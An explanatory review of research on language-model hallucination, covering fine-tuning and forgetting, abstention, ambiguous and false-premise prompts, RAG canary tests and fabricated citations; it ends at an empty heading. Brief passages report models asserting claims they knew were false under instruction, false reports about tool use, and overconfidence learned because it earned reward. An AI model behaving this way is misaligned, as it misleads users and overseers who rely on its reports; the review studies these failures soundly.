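Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used closed-book questions to test how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned more of them, its errors on facts it had known before rose in proportion. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage, as did changing the training answers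 for unknown facts to "I don't know".

Before fine-tuning, the model in this experiment could correctly answer the questions it later got wrong, so these errors are not knowledge gaps in the usual sense. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) call the effect forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

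They considered three explanations: fine-tuning might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might disturb stored facts about similar things. To compare these, they taught the model that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss of old knowledge depended on the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

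| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mixed names with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mixed names with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the mixed names cost up to 39 points and the identifiers no more than 4. A shortage of storage should have caused losses in both cases, and so should a learned habit of answering, because the number of unknown facts was the same. Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of memory, in which one training step that places Bergadena in Greece also changes the model's answer about Milan:

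change in score for "Greece" = η × g × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, and g measures how strongly the step pushes towards "Greece". Enough of these steps can raise "Greece" above "Italy" as the answer for Milan if the names overlap a lot, but they have almost no effect on that answer if the names barely overlap.

This is good evidence about lost knowledge, but the test questions were all about facts the model had known, so it doesn't rule out a learned habit of answering questions whose answers the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost facts may still be in the model but harder to recall. They cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 with a method that keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

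Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied which facts were new to the model. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, with every fact of one kind, such as subject of study, being new. Accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on unrelated questions from Wikidata also fell. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. The person's name in the question also had less weight in the model's attention computation.

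Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of this damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested a similar remedy, mixing old facts into the new training data, but it helped only partly, and models lost old knowledge faster than they gained new knowledge. Different training schedules may explain why the results differ. The paper also found that models made overconfident wrong predictions as soon as they began to acquire facts during pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the only source of false confidence.

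### The same gap, a different answer

A model that lacks a fact can answer correctly only by luck or inference, but it can still abstain rather than give a false answer. The clearest evidence comes from questions about invented names. None of the 13 models in *HalluLens* had any facts to draw on about animals that don't exist, yet their fabrication rates ranged from 7% to 86%.

Those models differ in many other ways. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B allow a closer comparison because they are successive releases of the same size. For every 100 answerable questions in *HalluLens*, the older model refused 52, answered 30 correctly and answered 18 incorrectly. The newer one refused 20, answered 40 correctly and answered 40 incorrectly. It also accepted 41% of the invented things, compared with 24% for the older model. The researchers suggest that training after pretraining may explain such differences.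 Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge here, because the older model may have known many of the answers it withheld.

Jackson and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models with the same accuracy. On the original AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% of the questions right. Grok 4 gave false answers to 64% of the remaining questions, or about 39 per 100 questions asked, and GPT-5 to 81%, or about 49 per 100. The two models may have known different facts, so this is weaker evidence than the results with invented names.

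The best control is to keep the model fixed and change only its instructions, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. When they changed the stated scoring rule, the model replaced nearly all its abstentions with answers, most of them false. Because its parameters were the same, a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the change.

Training can also shift the balance between answering and abstaining. Gekhman and colleagues showed this when they replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues, cited by Dang and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. When the model can't answer a question, it will therefore tend to give a confident answer or abstain, depending on which of these the training examples contained.

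Across the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested, scores on invented names, later events and obscure facts were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.95. We would expect this if each model had a general tendency to answer or to abstain. However, most models in *HalluLens* refused more often about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so something in those models must also respond to how familiar the subject is. Researchers have looked for this signal in models' internal states.

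## Experiments on ambiguous, insufficient and misleading prompts

When researchers ask about an invented animal or an obscure person, the question is usually clear and the model lacks the fact. In other experiments, the prompt itself leaves something out, includes something false or has more than one meaning. These three problems need different responses, though people often call them all "ambiguous context".

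| Problem with the prompt | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid readings | "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. | Give both dates, or ask which one the user means |
| Missing information | "How much of this medicine should I take?", without the medicine's name | Ask which medicine it is |
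| False premise | "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | Say that she won only two |
| Document that omits the answer | A contract that doesn't mention notice, with the question "What notice period does this contract require?" | Say that the contract doesn't give one |
| Document that contradicts what the model has stored | An article that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, with the question "When does the article say the battle took place?" | Answer 1067, and add that the accepted date is 1066 |

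A poor reply to one of these prompts can still be true. Either date for the Harry Potter film is true on one reading of the question, so a grader with a single reference date may mark a true answer wrong. A model may also remember a fact that the document omits and give an answer that is true but unsupported by the document. But when a prompt asks for the year of a third Nobel Prize that was never won, any year the model gives is false.

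### Three wrong answers about PGGB

PGGB can stand for at least two things: the Production Guild of Great Britain and PanGenome Graph Builder, a genetics program. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, all three invented an answer.

The models gave names that belong to no real guild or program, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", so ambiguity alone can't explain these replies. A model that had learned both meanings and picked the wrong one would have named a real guild or program.

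We could test whether the model lacked the knowledge by adding to the question that PGGB is a trade body in the film industry. If the model then names the guild, it had stored the name, but the original question wasn't enough to elicit it. If it invents a different film body, the error persists without the ambiguity, and the model either lacks the name or can't recall it.

The clue must not give the answer away. If we wrote "British trade body", a model could guess that "GB" means "Great Britain" without having learned the name. We could also keep the original question and add that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. If the model then abstains, its first answer came partly from a tendency to answer by default, so better knowledge isn't the only possible remedy.

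A single set of initials can't show how much ambiguity matters in general. For that, researchers need four kinds of question:

| | Fact the model can state when asked clearly | Fact the model can't state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question | "In cancer testing, what does PSA stand for?" | "What does PGGB, the film industry body, stand for?" |
| Ambiguous question | "What does PSA stand for?" | "What does PGGB stand for?" |

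PSA can mean prostate-specific antigen or public service announcement, and current models very probably know both. PGGB belongs in the right-hand column only if a test confirms that the model can't produce the guild's name. If e is the share of replies that are confident and false, the effect of ambiguity in each column is:

known facts: e(ambiguous, known) − e(clear, known)

unknown facts: e(ambiguous, unknown) − e(clear, unknown)

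Suppose a model gives false answers to 2% of clear questions and 4% of ambiguous ones about facts it has learned, and to 60% of clear questions and 62% of ambiguous ones about facts it hasn't. Ambiguity then adds two percentage points and missing knowledge adds 58. A researcher who compared clear questions about famous things with ambiguous questions about obscure ones would see the rate rise from 2% to 62%, and might blame ambiguity for the whole increase.

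### Questions with several valid readings

In *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues had annotators examine 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and found that more than half were ambiguous. Models had to find every plausible answer to a question and, for each one, rewrite the question so that only that answer fit.

This dataset pairs each ambiguous question with clear versions of the same question, as a controlled test requires. But the researchers scored how well a model covered the valid answers, so a model that gave one correct release date and missed the other would lose marks without having stated anything false. The work also predates chatbots that can ask users what they mean.

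It is unproven that questions with several readings cause more confident errors when a model has the facts. Testing this would require selecting questions whose clear versions the model answers correctly, and then asking it the ambiguous versions. AmbigQA doesn't report this comparison, and three replies about PGGB can't replace it.

Ambiguous questions can raise the measured error rate because graders may accept only one reading. Several benchmark developers have removed these questions, which makes the scores easier to interpret, but the benchmarks then can't be used to measure how models handle ambiguity.

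### Questions with missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models decline to give a definite answer when they should. Some questions lack a necessary detail or have a false premise. Others have no known answer, depend on opinion, or involve outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better. Training models to reason before they answer made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers explicitly train such models.

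One possible reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), is that reasoning models learn to be overconfident about uncertain answers because this can earn a high reward in training. This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks, but concerns the rewards that shape the model directly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often don't abstain when it can't.

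OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the recall of two reasoning models on AbstentionBench, which is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. GPT-5 with thinking scored 0.53, and the older o3 scored 0.44. GPT-5 therefore failed to abstain on 47% of these questions, but that isn't a rate of false answers, since a definite answer to an opinion question may be neither true nor false. Needless abstention also doesn't lower recall, so a model that never answered would score 1.

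#### Questions about images that aren't there

OpenAI tested a more extreme case by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks. It removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or set impossible coding problems, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The low rate suggests that such training works, at least on tasks close to those in training. The gain on AbstentionBench was much smaller, which may mean the training carried over only partly to other unanswerable questions. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive.

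OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two later models' results separately for prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer and prompts with lenient ones.

| Model | Rate in the GPT-5 announcement | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 9% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1 with thinking | not reported | 34.3% | 34.1% |
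| GPT-5.2 with thinking | not reported | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict prompt might tell the model to output only an integer. A model that follows this rule can't report that the image is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule, which partly explains its high rate. If the two sets of questions were otherwise alike, the 35-point gap between strict and lenient prompts comes from the wording rather than from missing knowledge, because the model lacked the same image in both cases. However, the wording made almost no difference for GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions under lenient prompts.

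These figures don't predict how often a model invents things in ordinary use. OpenAI also monitored large samples of ChatGPT traffic for several kinds of deceptive replies, including fabricated facts and false reports about tools. The rate of such replies fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 did worse when images were missing.

GPT-5.2 handled failed searches much better than missing images. When OpenAI made every call to the browsing tool return an error, the model's reply was deceptive 9.1% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 9.4%. The model may have noticed failed searches more often because they left an error message in the prompt, while the only sign of a missing image was a question that referred to it. OpenAI didn't test this explanation.

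#### Asking for what is missing

A good reply to an incomplete question often asks for the missing detail. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models mathematics, logic and planning problems that each lacked one necessary piece of information, and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They had difficulty even when they could solve the complete version of a problem.

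That last comparison is valuable because it separates the ability to solve a problem from the ability to notice what information the problem is missing. But the test required models to pick a clarifying question, so they couldn't give a confident false answer instead.

Better overall performance doesn't guarantee better clarification either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that graders score against criteria written for each one. On the "Consensus" version, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. Yet it asked for context much less often, which OpenAI lists as a weakness when information may be missing. A user who leaves out a symptom could therefore get a worse reply from GPT-5.4 than from GPT-5.2.

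Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar split between missing inputs and missing facts. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs, or make up the content of something missing from the prompt. But on closed-book questions it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers.

These experiments give good evidence that missing information leads to unsupported answers, and that training and output rules change how often this happens. They are weaker evidence about ambiguity, because removing a chart from a question about its highest bar takes away the information needed to answer it but leaves the question with only one meaning.

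### Questions with a false premise

Many tests of invented facts are also tests of false premises. When *HalluLens* asked for a description of an animal that doesn't exist, the prompt implied that it did. It included no prompts that left open whether the animal was real, so we can't tell how much the implied premise added to a general tendency to answer.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time in a dedicated test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards.

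A model could fail this test because it hasn't learned the relevant fact or because it defers to the user. To reject the question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, a model must have learned that she won only two. A smaller model such as Haiku may accept more false premises because it has learned fewer facts, because it defers more often, or both.

We can separate these explanations by asking the model "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?" in a new conversation. If it answers "two" but gave a year for the third prize in the first conversation, the premise caused an error that the model's knowledge could have prevented. If it answers "three", the premise may have made no difference.

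The MASK benchmark tests whether pressure can make a model assert something that contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged that they would do little harm.

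These results show that a prompt can produce a false answer even when the model has the right fact. Simhi and colleagues also found that small models gave high-certainty wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly in a plainer prompt. But an instruction to assert a falsehood is more forceful than a mistaken assumption in a question. False premises plausibly raise confident error when knowledge is held fixed, but the published rejection rates don't show by how much.

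### Documents that don't contain the answer

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to make a model answer from their own documents. The system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. These passages may be on the right subject but not contain enough information to answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages held enough information to answer them. Large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when they were not. Insufficient passages sometimes helped a model correctly answer a question it got wrong without them, perhaps because they supplied part of the information it needed. A system that abstained whenever its passages were insufficient would lose those correct answers.

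Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products in August 2026. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 didn't contain the answer. They hadn't planned this, but they kept those 18 questions as "canaries", which a system that answers only from its documents should decline to answer.

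Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product. The researchers turned thinking off or set it as low as possible. The numbers of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the counts in their paper.

| Product and model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 6 | 3 | 16.7% |
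| OpenAI with GPT-5.4 | 42 | 6 | 6 | 22.2% |
| Google with Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 33 | 20 | 98.1% |

#### Why a right answer counts as a violation

Any answer to a canary is a violation, even a correct one, because the model must have recalled, inferred or guessed it rather than found it in the documents. The researchers argue that a company buys such a product to get answers from its own files, and that a correct answer from memory shows the product will answer without support from them. If the question were about a private contract, the model would have no correct answer to recall, and the same behaviour could produce a fabrication. They present this risk as a hypothesis, since all their questions were about public facts.

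Someone who only wants to know a public fact may judge Google's product less harshly, because it gave 33 right answers where the stricter products gave six each. But it also gave 20 wrong ones, so 37% of its canary trials ended in a false answer, compared with 11% for OpenAI's product and 6% for CustomGPT.ai's. The violation rate measures whether answers are supported, so we need the "Wrong" column to count confident false answers.

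Under the scoring rule, a correct answer normally earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, but a correct answer to a canary also loses four. This penalty lowered the average score of Google's product by 0.055 points but didn't change the ranking of the three products, in which OpenAI's came first, Google's second and CustomGPT.ai's third.

#### What made the products differ

On the other 982 questions, where the documents did contain the answer, Google's product answered wrongly about 2.4% of the time. Its rate of false answers was about 15 times as high on the canaries. The rate for CustomGPT.ai's product rose from about 2.2% on the other questions to 5.6% on the canaries. Missing answers probably caused much of the increase for Google's product, but the canaries may also be harder questions, since they concern facts that were missing even from pages chosen to answer them.

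According to do Rosario and colleagues, the products differed because of their policies for weak search results. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 other questions, and in 258 of those cases (89%) it cited no sources. Google's search attached passages to practically every question, and Google's product almost always answered. A passage on roughly the right subject may make a model more likely to answer, but the products also differ in their models and instructions, so the experiment can't isolate this effect.

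CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though it was the only one not instructed to rely on the documents. The researchers gave OpenAI's and Google's products that instruction, along with wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their logs. They also acknowledge that its product's lead over OpenAI's is only one canary in 18, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Google's product and the other two is large enough to matter despite the small sample.

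The study also tested GPT-5.4 without documents. It answered 84% of the 1,000 questions, and only 34% of those answers were right. OpenAI's product, which used the same model with documents, got 98% of its answers right. Documents therefore prevented far more false answers than they caused.

The researchers exempted the model without documents from the count only for the 18 canary questions. Its replies to those questions would be the most useful comparison, because they would show how the same model handles the same knowledge gap without passages to read. If it declined more often without passages, the insufficient documents would be encouraging false answers. The published logs should make this comparison possible, though 18 questions would give only a rough result.

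#### When the gap is plain to see

Şenol and colleagues placed the document in the prompt and removed one value from it. They also ran a control that many studies lack, asking the models to find facts that a document did state. All the models did this almost perfectly, so poor reading can't explain why some did much worse than others on the main test.

Models nearly always abstained or hedged on the document questions that the researchers checked most closely, but Google's product answered 53 of 54 canaries. Part of this difference may be due to the kind of fact requested. A model may have a plausible answer in memory to a question about a public fact, and 33 of the 53 answers were right. It is less likely to have one for a value specific to a particular document. If this explanation is right, a model with partial knowledge would be more likely to answer without support than a model with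 none.

### When memory and document disagree

A document can also contain an answer that conflicts with the model's memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. A passage about *Animal Farm*, for example, might name Jane Austen as its author instead of George Orwell. They then compared how often a model gave the original name and how often it gave the substitute:

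memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio ranges from zero, if the model always followed the passage when it gave either name, to one, if it always ignored the change. Ji and colleagues reported in their survey that large models trained specifically to answer questions from passages often gave the answer they had stored instead.

Later chatbots behaved differently. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked each model a question without a document to find out what it had stored, then wrote passages that contradicted its answer. The models readily switched to the answer in a contradictory passage if it was coherent and convincing. When given one passage that supported their original answer and another that contradicted it, they tended to keep the original answer.

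This design controls for the model's knowledge better than most, because the researchers recorded the model's answer before they changed the prompt. The results show that a document can turn a correct answer into a false one. A single rate of "hallucination under conflict" would be hard to interpret, because a model that follows a wrong passage is faithful to it but factually incorrect, while a model that relies on its memory when the passage is a recent correction is both unfaithful and incorrect. The prompt needs to make clear whether the user wants to know what the document states or what is true.

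### Controls that would isolate the prompt

According to Şenol and colleagues, Yin and colleagues tested twenty models on the SelfAware dataset, which pairs questions that nobody can answer with answerable counterparts. The answerable questions are a control for needless abstention, so the test shows whether a model abstains selectively. However, a question that nobody can answer differs from one with several meanings.

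A fuller test would start with facts that a model consistently states correctly when asked clear questions, and a matched set that it can't state. Researchers would write an ambiguous, an incomplete and a misleading version of each question, with similar length and vocabulary. The model could ask for clarification or abstain, and wouldn't have to output a number. Graders would accept answers based on any valid reading of the question, and label false answers separately from true but unsupported ones.

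The choice of facts matters as much as the wording of the prompts. Ambiguity might have little effect on facts the model knows very well, because the model would easily find the correct reading. With invented facts, there would be no right answer for ambiguity to obscure. The most sensitive test would use facts that the model states correctly in most but not all attempts, because a change in the prompt could then raise or lower its accuracy.

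## Fabricated references, quotations and court cases

A reference to a paper has a predictable form: authors, a year, a title, a journal or conference, page numbers and often a DOI, which is a permanent identifier for the paper. A model can learn this form from millions of examples without learning anything about a given paper. References to court cases are similar, with the names of the parties, a volume of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model may be able to guess the gist of a quotation from the speaker's known views, but not the exact words.

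Some details are also easier to guess than others. A model can use the topic to guess likely title words and author names, but it has almost nothing to help it guess a page number. A reference is correct only if every detail is. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of seven details right, independently of the others, only about 48% of its references would be entirely correct.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured the accuracy of each detail in a reference separately. They asked nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer science topics. The models could not search and had to fill in five details for every reference, which left little room to express doubt. The researchers checked the resulting 108,000 references against a publication database and the web. The table gives the share of correct details for three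 of the models when the prompt asked for 15 references.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13% | 40% | 41% | 39% | 54% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8% | 34% | 34% | 26% | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% | 29% | 27% | 23% | 20% | 3% |

All nine models did worst on authors, perhaps because a list of names has more chances for error than a single year. Qwen2.5-32B's surprisingly high DOI score may be partly due to the checking method, which looked papers up by DOI first, even though a working DOI can belong to a different paper.

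Correct details also tended to occur together. Qwen2.5-32B got all five details right in 8% of its references. If it had got each detail right independently, at the rates in the table, the figure would have been about 0.4%. The difference suggests that the model had learned some papers almost completely and others hardly at all.

### One false reference, field by field

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of citations in computing education research, describes a false reference from the published literature.

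| Detail | In the reference | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The title of a real paper | Right |
| Venue | The place where that paper appeared | Right |
| Authors | Prominent researchers in computing education | All wrong |
| Year | 2023 | The named researchers published nothing together that year |
| Publisher and pages | ACM, 974–980 | Normal in form, which is no evidence that the pages are right |

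A model with no information about the paper would be unlikely to produce its exact title and venue. Prominent researchers have written many of the field's papers, so naming them as the authors was a sensible guess, though wrong. The model therefore appears to have recalled the title and venue and guessed the authors.

But whoever wrote the citing paper might have given a chatbot the title and venue and asked it to complete the reference. The model would then have needed no memory of the cited paper. We would need to see the prompt to know which happened.

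The same pattern has appeared when researchers knew the prompt. In a 2023 test by McGowan and colleagues, Google's Bard gave five references on a specialised psychiatric topic. All five had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors.

### Counting invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) reports that they found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. That leaves about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's with neither problem.

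Linardon tested whether how often GPT-4o invents references depends on how well studied the topic is. In June 2025, the researchers prompted it to write two literature reviews for each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other a specialised review of digital treatments, and to cite at least 20 peer-reviewed sources in each. They searched for every reference by hand and counted it as real if they found a work that closely matched both its title and its authors. By that rule, the computing education reference would count as invented.

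| Disorder | References | Fully accurate | Real, with errors | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 43% | 28% | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| All three | 176 | 44% | 36% | 20% |

Depression is by far the best known and most studied of the three disorders. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for it, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. It is therefore much easier to give 20 real sources for depression.

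The effect of a specialised topic was less clear. For binge eating disorder, 11 of the 24 references in the specialised review were invented, compared with 6 of 36 in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. GPT-4o wrote only one review per prompt, and errors in the same review may share a cause, so the 176 references across the six reviews are weaker evidence than 176 independent references would be.

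The most common error in references to real works was a wrong DOI, at 38%, while only 15% had a wrong author list. Linardon counted a referenced work as real only if its listed authors matched, so references with entirely wrong authors were classed as invented. This helps explain the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that authors were the least accurate detail. A working DOI did not guarantee that a reference was real, since 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

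### Distorted papers or invented ones?

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger test, in which ten models without search produced 69,557 references in four subjects. A program looked for each one in three databases and scored the best match out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

The shares below are calculated from Naser's counts.

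| Score of best match | Naser's category | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Confirmed | 58% |
| 65 to 79 | Probably real | 24% |
| 50 to 64 | Near miss | 13% |
| 30 to 49 | Distant resemblance | 2% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 3% |

Naser's headline hallucination rates run from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They count every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, including those rated "probably real". But when a second model searched the web for 75 of the "probably real" references, it found 71. If we count that category as real, the rates run from 9% to 24%, and Kimi K2.5 has the highest rate instead of Claude 4.5 Haiku.

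Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers and seldom invent them, but some of the "near misses" may be inventions that happen to share a few words with a real title. Under the scoring rule, a reference with an invented title can still get 40 points if its author and year match some real paper, and it then needs a title similarity of only about 17% to reach 50. The rule can also confirm a reference with the wrong authors, as it would for the computing education reference, which would get 60 points for its title and 20 more if the year is right.

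Here too, the models gave more false references on less familiar material. On the stricter count, 27% of references in language processing and AI were false, compared with 50% in structural engineering, which has less of its literature freely available online. All ten models also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works instead of "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser gives rates of 74% and 55% for these two requests, but both are above the 42% for the whole sample, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

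*GhostCite* (2026) found the same trend in a test of 13 models, whose overall rates of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%. The rate was 28% for works dated 2000 and 99% for works dated 2025. A model is very unlikely to have learned about a paper that appeared after its training data ends, so many of the errors on the newest works must come from knowledge gaps.

Larger models fabricated references less often. On the looser count, Llama 4 Maverick had a rate of 12% and the smaller Llama 4 Scout 18%, and GPT-5-mini had half the rate of GPT-5-nano. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity leads models to invent references. Newer models didn't always do better, since Claude 4.5 Haiku did slightly worse than its predecessor on both counts.

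### References from models that can search

A model that can search can copy a reference instead of reconstructing it from memory. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan and Malki, 2024) tested six chatbots on the same ten medical prompts. Elicit and SciSpace, which are built to search research papers, produced almost no false references. Bing, which could search the web, did as badly as ChatGPT 3.5.

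*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten newer systems cited. An address counted as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of addresses were hallucinated, though some of these may once have existed, since the archive is incomplete.

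The highest rate, 13.3%, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%. Another 6.6% of its addresses were dead but archived, so it had probably found real pages through an outdated index. None of the broken links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search had been archived. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written some addresses without retrieving them, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this.

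A tool that tests each web address reduced the share of broken ones to below 1% for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool also checks only that a page exists, and the HalluHard results showed that models with search still often cite a real source for a claim it doesn't support.

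UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools using retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Does creativity cause the errors?

People sometimes blame invented references on a model being too "creative". That might mean that the sampling was too random, that the user asked for imaginative writing, or that the model had to write at length. Each explanation needs a different test.

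#### Temperature

If pᵢ is a token's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model is choosing an author's surname, treated here as one token. In one case, the right name has a probability of 0.7 and two wrong names have 0.2 and 0.1. In the other, the right name has 0.3 and the wrong names have 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows how often the model would pick the right name.

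| Temperature | Right name at 0.7 | Right name at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 24% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 32% |

A higher temperature therefore adds errors where the right name is the model's most probable choice, but slightly reduces them where a wrong name is. The added errors would compound over a reference, since a single wrong name makes the whole reference wrong.

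Naser's repeated prompts suggest that sampling affects references, which fits the link Ji and colleagues reported between top-k sampling and hallucination. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. A lower temperature should remove some of the one-off references, but it can't ensure that the reference a model gives most often is real. Even among the repeated references, 11% had no confirmed match.

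None of this evidence directly measures the effect of temperature. Naser varied the model, the subject and the age of the works requested, and Chen and colleagues varied the model, the citation style and the number of references. A direct test would repeat the same requests at several temperatures and count the references that were correct in every detail.

#### Imaginative requests

The prompts in these studies asked for real sources for academic purposes, and the models invented many anyway, so the error can occur without a request for imaginative writing. Such a request might still make errors more frequent. Researchers could test this by asking for the same real facts in an essay and in a short story. They would have to tell the model which details must be true, because an invented quotation in a story is a mistake only if the user wanted a real one.

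Asking for references has a clearer effect. Naser also gave the models the topics without asking for sources, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. The program applied stricter rules to these answers, so it may have missed informal mentions. Naser concludes from this that the prompt induces the hallucination, but an answer without references can't contain a false one, whatever the model knows.

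#### Long answers

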